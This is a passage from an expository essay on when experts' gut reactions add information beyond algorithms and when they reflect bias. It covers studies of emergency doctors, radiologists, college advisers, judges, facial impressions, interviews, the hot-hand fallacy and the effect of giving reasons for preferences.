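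Some of this success may come from counting urgent procedures as bad outcomes, since a patient had to be in hospital to have one. This is less of a problem because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because the researchers could see whether patients who were sent home came back. But they could not see patients who went to a different hospital group, and they counted those patients as having had no bad outcome.

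The result also doesn't show that the doctors used intuition. An emergency doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score, and give this as her reason for admitting the patient. To test gut reactions, researchers would have to record them separately and compare patients who match on both the score and every reason the doctor could state.

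### Finding the cases where judgement helps

ExpertTest can show that doctors know something extra without showing which patients that knowledge helps. Finding those patients by comparing identical records is difficult because few patients share the same record. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 of the bleeding patients by identical values on the nine facts. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients.

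The method in Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, uses larger groups. The researchers first choose a class of algorithms, such as all small decision trees. They then divide the cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class can predict the outcome to any useful extent. A group is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

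where α is a small number and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The algorithms may know that a group is at high risk, but they can't tell which of its members will become ill. If the expert's judgement still tracks the outcome within the group, a simple regression on that judgement will improve the predictions:

error with the judgement + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

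Suppose half of a group is ill and no algorithm can distinguish the ill from the healthy. An algorithm can then do no better than assign everyone a 50% risk, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A doctor worries about half the group, and 70% of those she worries about are ill, compared with 30% of the others. The covariance between her worry and illness is 0.10, so by the formula, using her judgement should reduce the error by at least 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and the error does fall to 0.21. In a group where the covariance is zero, the regression gives her judgement no weight.

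They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But there were 148 X-rays, or 29.6% of the total, on which all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and here the radiologists' readings were still related to the truth. The published percentages imply these counts:

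| Reader | Collapses found, of 106 | Normal lungs recognised, of 42 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 41 |

The radiologists recognised some normal lungs that every algorithm got wrong, but they also missed collapses. Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist in this group would therefore barely reduce errors, and might increase them. The readings are more useful for adjusting the estimated risk. Before any radiologist looks, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapse. This rises to 79% if radiologist 1 sees a collapse and falls to 49% if she does not.

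The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their extra information was in the images. The eight algorithms failed to extract it, but a better one might. The study also took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the truth, so a mistake that radiologists commonly make could have looked like extra information.

Another task in the same paper was closer to a gut reaction. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve puzzles to get out of an "escape room", and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Some had first seen up to 12 examples with the answers, and others had seen none. An algorithm using 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. But among photographs that small decision trees could not tell apart, people's guesses still helped predict success,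 even when the guessers had seen no examples.

Alur and colleagues applied the method to the bleeding patients and found seven groups. The doctors' decisions carried information that small decision trees could not extract, but using the decisions only lowered the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.144 to 0.136 among 724 new patients, which was not a significant improvement. The p-value below 0.001 in the earlier test is strong evidence that the doctors knew something extra, but it doesn't measure how much.

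The groups may still help a hospital decide when to ask for a doctor's judgement. One possible policy would let doctors decide only in the group where their judgement helped most, and use fixed rules for the other 86% of patients. This would reduce the share of patients admitted, among those who did not need hospital care, from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it would catch only 97.4% of those who did need it, below the 99% that medical guidelines require.

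### College advisers

In these medical studies, the researchers treated the expert's judgement as a prediction. A college adviser's recommendation is harder to test because she intends it to change what happens to the student.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flags students at risk. Their data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings, in which the advisers recorded which of 20 actions they had taken. The researchers adapted ExpertTest by swapping the advisers' actions between similar students. They found five actions that were related to how students did later:

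| Adviser's action | Outcome | Students who received it did | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed a degree plan | Average grade of at least 3.5 | Better | 0.040 |
| Told the student to book an appointment | Average grade of at least 3.5 | Worse | 0.040 |
| Advised correcting a timetable | Average grade of at least 3.5 | Worse | Just under 0.050 |
| Discussed problems with progress | Average grade of at least 3.5 | Worse | Just under 0.050 |
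| Recommended a timetable | Enrolled the next term | Better | 0.040 |

These five made up 67% of all the actions the advisers took, but a link with later success or failure is not enough to show expertise. Schechtman and colleagues set three conditions for calling an action expertly targeted:

- It improves the student's outcome.
- The adviser chose it because of something the algorithm did not know.
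- It helps this student more because of that same fact.

For example, one student had a health condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together. This would help that student much more than most others.

An action that meets all three conditions will be related to the outcome among students with the same record, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly. Expertise therefore requires this relationship, but other causes can also produce it. For example, an action might help every student equally, or students who already plan to return might be the ones who ask for a timetable. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on the recorded facts, actions and outcomes cannot settle which explanation is right without further assumptions.

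They therefore also read the advisers' notes, which suggest that the three actions followed by worse grades were aimed at students already in trouble. For instance, when advisers told students to book an appointment, it was most often because the students had missed one or never made one. The notes also confirm that students often asked for timetable advice, so the link between that advice and enrolment may have little to do with the advisers' skill.

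The 67% figure is probably too high for another reason. The researchers matched students mainly on facts recorded at enrollment, not on later grades, so an adviser who was only reacting to last term's poor results could appear to know something the software did not. Missed appointments are also easy to record. The notes are better evidence than the test that some advisers used knowledge that would be hard to put in a database.

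### Information that changes no decision

A hunch can pass all these tests and still be useless for the decision at hand. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that the extra information matters to a hospital only if it would change what its doctors should do.

They measure this with boundary regret, which is how much one would lose by sticking to the original plan after learning about the hunch:

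boundary regret = value of the best action given the hunch − value, given the hunch, of the action chosen without it

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of being ill. Among such patients, the 40% who give the doctor a hunch have a 45% risk, and the other 60% have a 20% risk. The average risk is still 30%, since 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%.

Treatment gains 3 points if the patient is ill and costs 2 if the patient is well, while doing nothing scores zero. If the risk is p, the expected value of treatment is

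3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

so treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 40%. Without the hunch, the doctor should not treat a patient with a 30% risk. With the hunch, the risk is 45% and treatment is worth 5 × 0.45 − 2 = 0.25, so the boundary regret is 0.25. If she has no hunch, she should still not treat, and the boundary regret is zero. On average, the hunch is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 points per case.

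Now suppose treatment gains only 2 points if the patient is ill, which raises the threshold to 50%. The hunch changes the estimated risk as much as before, but 45% is no longer enough to justify treatment, so the hunch has no value. It would also have no value if the threshold were 10%, because the doctor should then treat everyone. In this example, the hunch has value only if the threshold is between 20% and 45%.

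Shah and colleagues prove that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the expert, as long as the probabilities are correct and the list of possible actions is fixed. This is a version of an older result in decision theory. The equality holds because the risks with and without the hunch average out to the original risk, so knowing about the hunch gives no average benefit if one sticks to the original plan. All the benefit comes from cases in which the plan changes.

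They tested the idea on chest X-rays, using one model, five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They kept the X-rays, the readings and the estimated probabilities the same and changed only the rewards for correct answers:

| Reward for correct answers | Risk above which to report disease | Correlation between better prediction and boundary regret | Combinations with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
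|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Finding disease counts five times as much | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| Clearing a healthy patient counts five times as much | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. In the third setting, the model rarely gave a risk near 5/6, so even a surprising reading almost never changed the best action. The correlation of −0.11 comes from only seven combinations, but the fall from 25 to seven is good evidence for the argument.

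The difference matters when a radiologist can check only some of a hospital's X-rays. With equal rewards and 10% of cases checked, choosing the cases with the highest expected boundary regret gained 0.088 points per case. Choosing those closest to the model's threshold gained 0.074, and choosing those where the radiologist was likely to add the most information gained 0.046, only a little more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. In the third setting, none of these methods gained more than about 0.003.

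Boundary regret is harder to estimate than added information because it requires accurate probabilities and agreement on the rewards. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues shifted the model's odds by a factor of about 2.7. The method then wrongly indicated that consulting the expert had value in about half of the cases where it had none. People may also disagree about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat a healthy patient.

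The value of a hunch also depends on which actions are available. If the treatment threshold is 50%, a doctor with a hunch about a patient at 45% risk should not treat, but she could ask the patient to come back tomorrow. Suppose a return visit gains 1 point if the patient is ill and loses 0.6 if the patient is well. Its expected value is then 0.12 at a risk of 45% and negative at 30% or 20%, so the hunch has some value again. A hunch too weak to justify treatment alone may also justify it when combined with another sign, such as a worried parent. Hunches are therefore worth recording even if they rarely change a decision on their own.

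### Missing and altered outcomes

All these methods require a record of outcomes, which often covers only some of the cases. A university learns how well its own students do, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done there. If an interviewer's bad feeling about an applicant leads to a rejection, nobody can check that feeling against the applicant's grades. The accuracy of her hunches among the students who got in may be quite different from their accuracy among all applicants.

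The judgement can also change the outcome. The physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands would probably have passed ExpertTest, while a doctor whose hunches led to successful early treatment could fail it. The test works best when researchers record a hunch before anyone acts on it and the hunch has no influence on what happens next. It would often be wrong to arrange this with a seriously ill patient.

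It would be fairly easy to test whether the flat-hunter's recoil detects damp. Her adviser could pair each flat she recoiled from with one she didn't, of similar age, construction and heating, and compare the moisture readings. He would have to measure every flat, including the ones she liked, to find out how much damp she had missed. But if her recoil expresses a dislike of dim rooms, there is no similar reading to compare it with.

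## When is a gut reaction only bias?

A hunch that fails a test for added information may only repeat what is already in the record, so failing the test does not prove bias. Showing bias requires evidence that something other than the merits of the case pushes the hunch in a particular direction. The evidence needed depends on how the reaction goes wrong.

### Tired radiologists

The simplest way to check whether tiredness affects judgment is to give the same people the same cases when they are fresh and when they are tired. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a smaller experiment, 12 radiologists scored 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after a night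 shift.

Hospital records also suggest that errors become more common late in long shifts. Ten trainees working such shifts interpreted 8,062 images. A later reader disagreed with them in a way that could have affected the patient in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift.

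But a few hours of continuous work doesn't seem to do the same harm. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts found as many cancers late in a session as early in it, and raised fewer false alarms. They called back 4.66% of women for more tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman. In part of the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on, so easier cases later in the session don't explain the drop.

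These experts chose when to take breaks, which may be why they kept performing so well. Rest may matter at night too. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found that, in a hospital that required 24 hours of rest before a night shift, reports needed no more correction at night than by day, though the night staff also had fewer reports to write per hour. Discounting a radiologist's impression because she has been reading for two hours would therefore probably be a mistake. The tenth hour of a shift is a better reason for a second look.

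### Judges after a football match

Researchers can't ask a judge to sentence the same person twice, so they look for events that change judges' moods but have nothing to do with the defendants. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, used the results of Louisiana State University's football team, which has a devoted following across the state. They examined 9,234 sentences that 209 judges gave to young first-time offenders during the football seasons between 1996 and 2012.

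A strong team wins more often in some months than in others, and those months might also differ in ways that affect sentences, so Eren and Mocan used bookmakers' predictions. Among games the team was expected to win by at least four points, which ones it lost should be mostly a matter of chance. It lost 14 of those 122 games, and sentences were about 32 days longer, or 6% of the average, in the week after such a loss. Neither unexpected wins nor losses in games that bookmakers expected to be close had a clear effect.

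Further checks support the idea that the judges' mood was responsible. Other colleges' games made no difference, and neither did games the Louisiana team had not yet played when the judge passed sentence. Judges who had earned their first degree at the university added about 72 days after an unexpected loss, while the others added 11, which could be chance. The extra time fell mainly on black defendants, who received about 43 more days, compared with 5 for white defendants. In an analysis that left football out, sentences for the two groups did not differ reliably. A bad mood may have brought out a prejudice that was otherwise hard to see, although the evidence for a racial difference is fairly weak.

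These results all come from 14 games. The 95% confidence interval for the main effect runs from roughly 6 to 58 days, so the true effect could be small. Chen and Loecher, in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning* (2025), found a similar but smaller effect in American immigration courts, where judges' asylum refusal rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher on the day after their city's professional team lost than on the day after it won.

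Even if the 32 days are real, bias was far from the only influence on the sentences. Young people convicted of felonies received 208 more days on average than those convicted of lesser offences, so the seriousness of the crime mattered much more than the football. The effect also shows how bias and noise can overlap. A loss pushes sentences in the same direction for a week, as a bias does, but good and bad weeks occur by chance, so over many seasons the same influence looks like noise.

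### The hungry judges

The most famous study of judges' moods has held up badly. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported on eight experienced Israeli judges ruling on parole requests. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The obvious interpretation is that hungry or tired judges make the easier decision, which is to deny parole.

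That interpretation holds only if the cases were heard in random order, and apparently they weren't. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show that sensible scheduling could also produce much of the pattern. A favourable ruling took about seven minutes and an unfavourable one about five. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can guess roughly how long the next case will take. She has time for a case she is likely to refuse but not for one she is likely to approve, so the last case before lunch will tend to be a refusal even if she isn't hungry.

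Lakens (2017) objects that the effect, about two standard deviations, is implausibly large. Effects that large in psychology tend to be nearly true by definition, such as the finding that ratings designed to be reliable are reliable. If hunger impaired judgement that much, people would have noticed long ago that most work done before lunch was poor. Hunger may still affect judges, but the study is not good evidence that it does.

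Claims about the weather have similar problems. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in their data. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect by two thirds, and extending the period from five years to thirty reversed its direction. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, sided with Spamann and blamed publication bias or some other selective reporting. Spamann also found no effect of temperature on federal judges' sentences from 1992 to 2003, which casts doubt on Kahneman's remark that sentences vary with the heat.

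### Automatic prejudice

The flat-hunter would still recoil from the agent's accent after eating lunch or if the sun came out. Researchers can detect this kind of prejudice by changing only the accent or the name, or by comparing what people do quickly with what they say they want after some thought.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, did both. They were interested in recommendation algorithms, which learn from people's clicks and choices. If people favour their own group more when they act without thinking, an algorithm that learns from thoughtless clicks should become more prejudiced than its users want to be. They express this in a formula:

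probability of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here u is how much the user wants to see a post, and g is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 if it comes from the user's own. The prejudice, b, is larger when the user is acting automatically. Suppose u is 2. The user will click on a post from her own group 88% of the time. If b is 0.2 when she takes her time, she will click on an equally welcome post from another group 83% of the time. If b rises to 0.5 when she hurries, this falls to 73%. (The formula only suits posts that people want to see. If u is negative, it makes them click *more* on posts from the other group.)

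To test the idea, Agan and colleagues asked people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation came with a real review and a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and sex. The researchers gave half the participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. The others got five minutes, were told this was not much, and watched a clock counting down in milliseconds.

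The researchers then trained an algorithm on the choices of each group and had both algorithms rank films for people whose choices they had not learned from:

| Experiment | Condition | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by one's own group | Extra places in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people of all races | Unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 |
| 981 people of all races | Hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 |
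| 753 white men | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 |
| 753 white men | Hurried | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 |

In the first experiment, hurried people favoured their own group about twice as much as people in the other condition, but the difference was only 1.7 percentage points and could be due to chance. The second experiment did not replicate this result. It showed no clear favouritism in either condition, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

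Both algorithms in the second experiment still ranked films from the user's own group higher. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes random variation and makes a small bias easier to detect. Ranking also exaggerates small differences, because a film that is only slightly more likely to be chosen moves up the list. But an algorithm can pick up a chance difference among the people it learned from and apply it to everyone. A gap in its rankings is therefore weaker evidence of human prejudice than a gap in people's choices.

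Larger experiments may help. In the trial registration *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*, Agan (2025) planned two with 1,600 white men each. Hurried participants would have five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because nobody knows how much time pressure it takes to make people choose automatically. Both were planned for July 2025, but the registration lists no results. EconPapers' *Details about Diag Davenport*, a list of one co-author's papers updated in April 2026, shows only the 2023 version of the study. Even these experiments may be too small, because each can reliably detect a difference between hurried and unhurried people only if it is at least 2.1 points, and the difference in the original experiment was 1.7.

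### Facebook's two rankings

Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 American users, people said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. If automatic behaviour causes the bias, News Feed should therefore be more biased than People You May Know.

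In the US audit, 662 users shared their screens on a video call. An assistant recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who posted. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The posts they least wanted to see from their own group ranked above posts from other groups that they wanted to see somewhat more.

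The users did not say they preferred posts from their own race. Their ratings for the two groups were very similar, and when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, nobody mentioned race. The researchers also recorded friend suggestions for 436 users and detected no bias in People You May Know. The data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

An audit of 200 users in India found the same pattern with religion in place of race. When Hindu and Muslim users rated posts equally, News Feed ranked those from their own group 1.11 places higher. People You May Know again had no detectable bias, but with so few users the researchers could not rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

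For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had liked or commented on. Posts by people of their own race made up 44.7% of the ten they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them and 59.9% of the ten they had reacted to. This suggests that people's clicks favour their own group more than their stated wishes do. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the posts they had reacted to didn't come from the 60 they rated.

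The audits show fairly convincingly that News Feed's order differed from what users said they wanted, but they are weaker evidence about why. News Feed and the friend-suggestion algorithm differ in many ways besides how much thought people give to their choices. Friends of the same race may also be closer friends, and users may react to a close friend's dull post out of loyalty, which would be neither thoughtless nor prejudiced. The researchers found the same bias when they left out family members, but close friendships could still explain it. The ratings also differed, since users rated how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend.

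*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless takes the audits as evidence that automatic behaviour makes News Feed biased, and cites the film experiment in support, though only the first experiment supports this. The idea is plausible, and a designer could use it by giving more weight to unhurried choices, but there is still little evidence that hurry itself increases prejudice.

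Slow judgements can be prejudiced too, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. If the flat-hunter thought for a week and still refused to rent from anyone with that accent, comparing the fast and slow judgements would show no difference. Changing the accent but keeping the flat the same would still reveal the prejudice.

### Faces and interviews

Some gut reactions are consistent, whether or not people are hurried, and go wrong because they rely on a poor cue. Most people form an impression of a stranger's character from the face within a fraction of a second, and they tend to agree about who looks trustworthy. They would also agree if they all shared the same mistaken stereotype, so checking the impressions requires comparing them with how the strangers behave.

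In a 2022 meta-analysis, *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Yong Zhi Foo and colleagues found a correlation of .14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. If both qualities follow a bell curve, someone who met two strangers and trusted the one with the more honest face would pick the more trustworthy one about 54% of the time. So there may be a little truth in these first impressions, but not enough to justify the confidence people place in them.

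Impressions of trustworthiness based on faces can do serious harm. In 2015 John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule found that among convicted murderers in Florida, those whose faces looked less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death rather than life in prison. They found the same pattern among people who had been wrongly convicted and later cleared. These people were innocent, so their faces can't have revealed guilt.

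Job interviews give people more information than a face does, but impressions from unstructured interviews are still a poor guide to how someone will do the job. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues, estimates their correlation with later performance at .19. For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme, the correlation is .42. On the same assumption as before, an employer choosing between two applicants would pick the better one about 56% of the time with unstructured interviews and 64% with structured ones. An influential 1998 review estimated the correlations at .38 and .51, but Sackett and colleagues argue that it overcorrected for the fact that researchers only see how the successful applicants perform.

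An interview can make a decision worse by drawing attention away from better evidence. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades. Their predictions were less accurate when they had interviewed the person than when they had only background facts such as earlier grades. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly answered according to a random rule. The interviewers didn't notice and still felt they had learned something about the person, an example of what Kahneman called the illusion of validity.

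### An appetite for sugar

A cue may also have stopped being useful. People like sweet things from birth. The usual explanation is that for most of human history sweetness signaled ripe fruit or honey, energy-rich foods that were hard to get, so a strong appetite for them helped people survive. This explanation is plausible, though it can't be tested by experiment. Sweet food is no longer scarce for most people.

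Researchers can test whether an old reaction, such as a liking for sweet food, still serves its purpose by changing how much people act on it. In *Dietary Sugars and Body Weight*, a 2013 review of trials, Lisa Te Morenga and colleagues found that adults who were told to eat less sugar ended up about 0.8 kg lighter than those who were not, and adults who ate more sugar gained a similar amount. Replacing sugar with other carbohydrates with the same calories made no difference to weight. Sweet food therefore seems to cause weight gain by leading people to eat more than they need, rather than through anything special about sugar.

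People really do enjoy sweet food, though, so an appetite for sugar is not simply an error. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues imagine someone who loves Doritos but keeps only a few small bags in the house, because she knows she would finish a large one. Her precaution suggests that she wants some Doritos but considers her appetite for them too strong. An adviser would go too far by either filling her cupboard with large bags or throwing out the small ones.

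Learned reactions can go out of date much faster than inherited ones. A buyer who learned to judge second-hand cars by their rust may be too trusting of a rust-free electric car with a worn battery. She can't detect this error from her past success, so she needs recent results with electric cars.

### The hot hand

Researchers can also be too quick to call a reaction a bias. Basketball fans and players have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* and found that players did about as well after a run of hits as after a run of misses. They concluded that fans were seeing patterns in chance. For about thirty years, the hot hand was a standard example of a cognitive illusion.

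Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo then found an error in the test, which they explain in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018). Suppose you toss a fair coin three times and write down what proportion of the tosses that came straight after a head were also heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
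| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In two of the sequences no toss follows a head, so there is nothing to write down. The average of the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12

or about 42%, although the coin is fair. If you count tosses instead of averaging over sequences, four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads, which is 50% as expected. The average over sequences is too low because it gives every sequence the same weight, even though HHH has two tosses that follow a head and THT has only one. Heads tend to bunch together in a few sequences, where they count for less.

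The 1985 study made the same mistake by calculating a percentage for each player and then averaging over players. Over 100 shots, a player who has a 50% chance of making each shot would be expected to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Players who did equally well in both situations therefore showed signs of a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this in the data from the study's controlled shooting experiment, the average improvement after a run of hits rose from about 3 percentage points to more than 10.

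The size of the real effect is uncertain. David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano (2022), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the correction but find that in the one experiment whose data they could analyse in full, the clear evidence came from a single player. They conclude that measuring the effect well would take much more data. The effect is harder to see in real games because a player who feels hot takes more difficult shots and defenders guard him more closely. Andrew Bocskocsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Hot Hand*, adjusted for the difficulty of each shot and estimated that a player on a good run improves by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

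Fans expect a much larger effect than that. In the 1985 study, they guessed on average that a player who makes half his shots would make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. They seem to have noticed a real pattern, at least in some players, and greatly exaggerated it. Researchers who tested the belief with a faulty statistic rejected all of it, including the part that seems accurate.

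## Does a reaction count for less when its owner cannot justify it?

Correcting a gut reaction requires a standard, which is usually the person's reflective judgement. Some AI researchers likewise treat people's deliberate preferences as their true ones. This can lead people to discount a reaction that its owner can't justify. Most people seem to favour deliberation, at least for problems with right answers. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025), people rated imaginary reasoners who reflected deeply higher than those who followed their intuition, even when both were equally accurate.

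But asking someone for reasons can change the reaction, and sometimes makes it a worse guide to what the person will like.

### Jams and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. According to JoVE, a video journal that teaches the experiment, Consumer Reports magazine had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that ratings correlated .55 with the experts' ranking among students who had not analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams, compared with .11 among those who had.

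In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Compared with a control group, both groups made choices that agreed less with the opinions of students who had taken the courses. Rating every attribute seems to have done harm in a different way from analysing reasons, by making the courses look more alike.

Experts are a questionable standard for matters of taste, since a student who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam is not making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women described why they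 liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose while the experimenter was out of the room. About three weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, and how much they liked it.

| | Did not give reasons | Gave reasons |
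|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Monet (1 to 9) | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Average rating of a cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 |
| Chose a Monet or Van Gogh | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (average of all the women = 0) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues think the women focused on reasons that were easy to put into words. It is easier to say that a caption is funny than to say what is good about Monet's water lilies. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had given (average correlation .93). At home they stopped thinking about those reasons, their usual taste returned, and the poster didn't suit it.

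This explanation predicts that women who gave reasons but still chose a Monet or Van Gogh would be as satisfied as the women in the control group. But their average satisfaction was −0.11, compared with +0.27 for control women who chose the same kind of poster, after adjusting for how much the women had liked it at first. Something besides a bad choice may therefore have lowered their satisfaction. However, the groups are very small, and the researchers reached only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster.

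Giving reasons seemed to do less harm to women who had taken more art courses, though this difference was not statistically reliable. People who know a subject well may be able to put what they like into words. Wilson and colleagues also expect little harm with something like a can opener, because people can easily state their real reasons for liking one. They cite evidence that people can attend to a feeling without disturbing it, as long as they don't try to explain it.

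The flat-hunter could make the same mistake. The low rent, large rooms and tram stop are easy to state, and all count in favour of the flat. If her adviser keeps asking why she doesn't want it, she may talk herself into taking it and spend a year in rooms she finds gloomy. Asking how she felt in each room is safer, because she doesn't have to explain the feeling.

### How far do these results go?

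Ben Newell and David Shanks raise several doubts about the jam study in their MIT Press Reader article. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have mixed up the jams or forgotten some of the flavours. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five people are too few to show much. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written, to appear consistent.

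Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, offer a simpler explanation for such results. They suggest that deliberation delays a person's first response, which weakens during the delay, making other responses more likely. This helps if the first response was wrong but hurts if it was right. In experiments they cite, three- and four-year-olds made fewer impulsive mistakes after a short wait, even when a distraction kept them from using the time to think. The researchers also found, in three experiments of their own, that people who had planned to think carefully were less swayed by whether a gamble was described in terms of gains or losses.

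On this view, the women in the poster study did worse after giving reasons because almost all of them would otherwise have picked a poster they went on to enjoy. But delay alone can't explain the result, since the control group also filled in a questionnaire before rating the posters, so what the women thought about during that time must have mattered too.

Whether explaining a judgment makes it worse also depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* (2022) found that when people judged photographs, explaining a choice made them pay more attention to less important qualities, while those who decided silently relied more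 on the most important one.

Putting things into words can also harm memory. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and found that those who then described the robber were worse at picking him out of a line-up. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2014 report, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points if people did it shortly before the line-up, but by only 4 points if they did it straight after the video.

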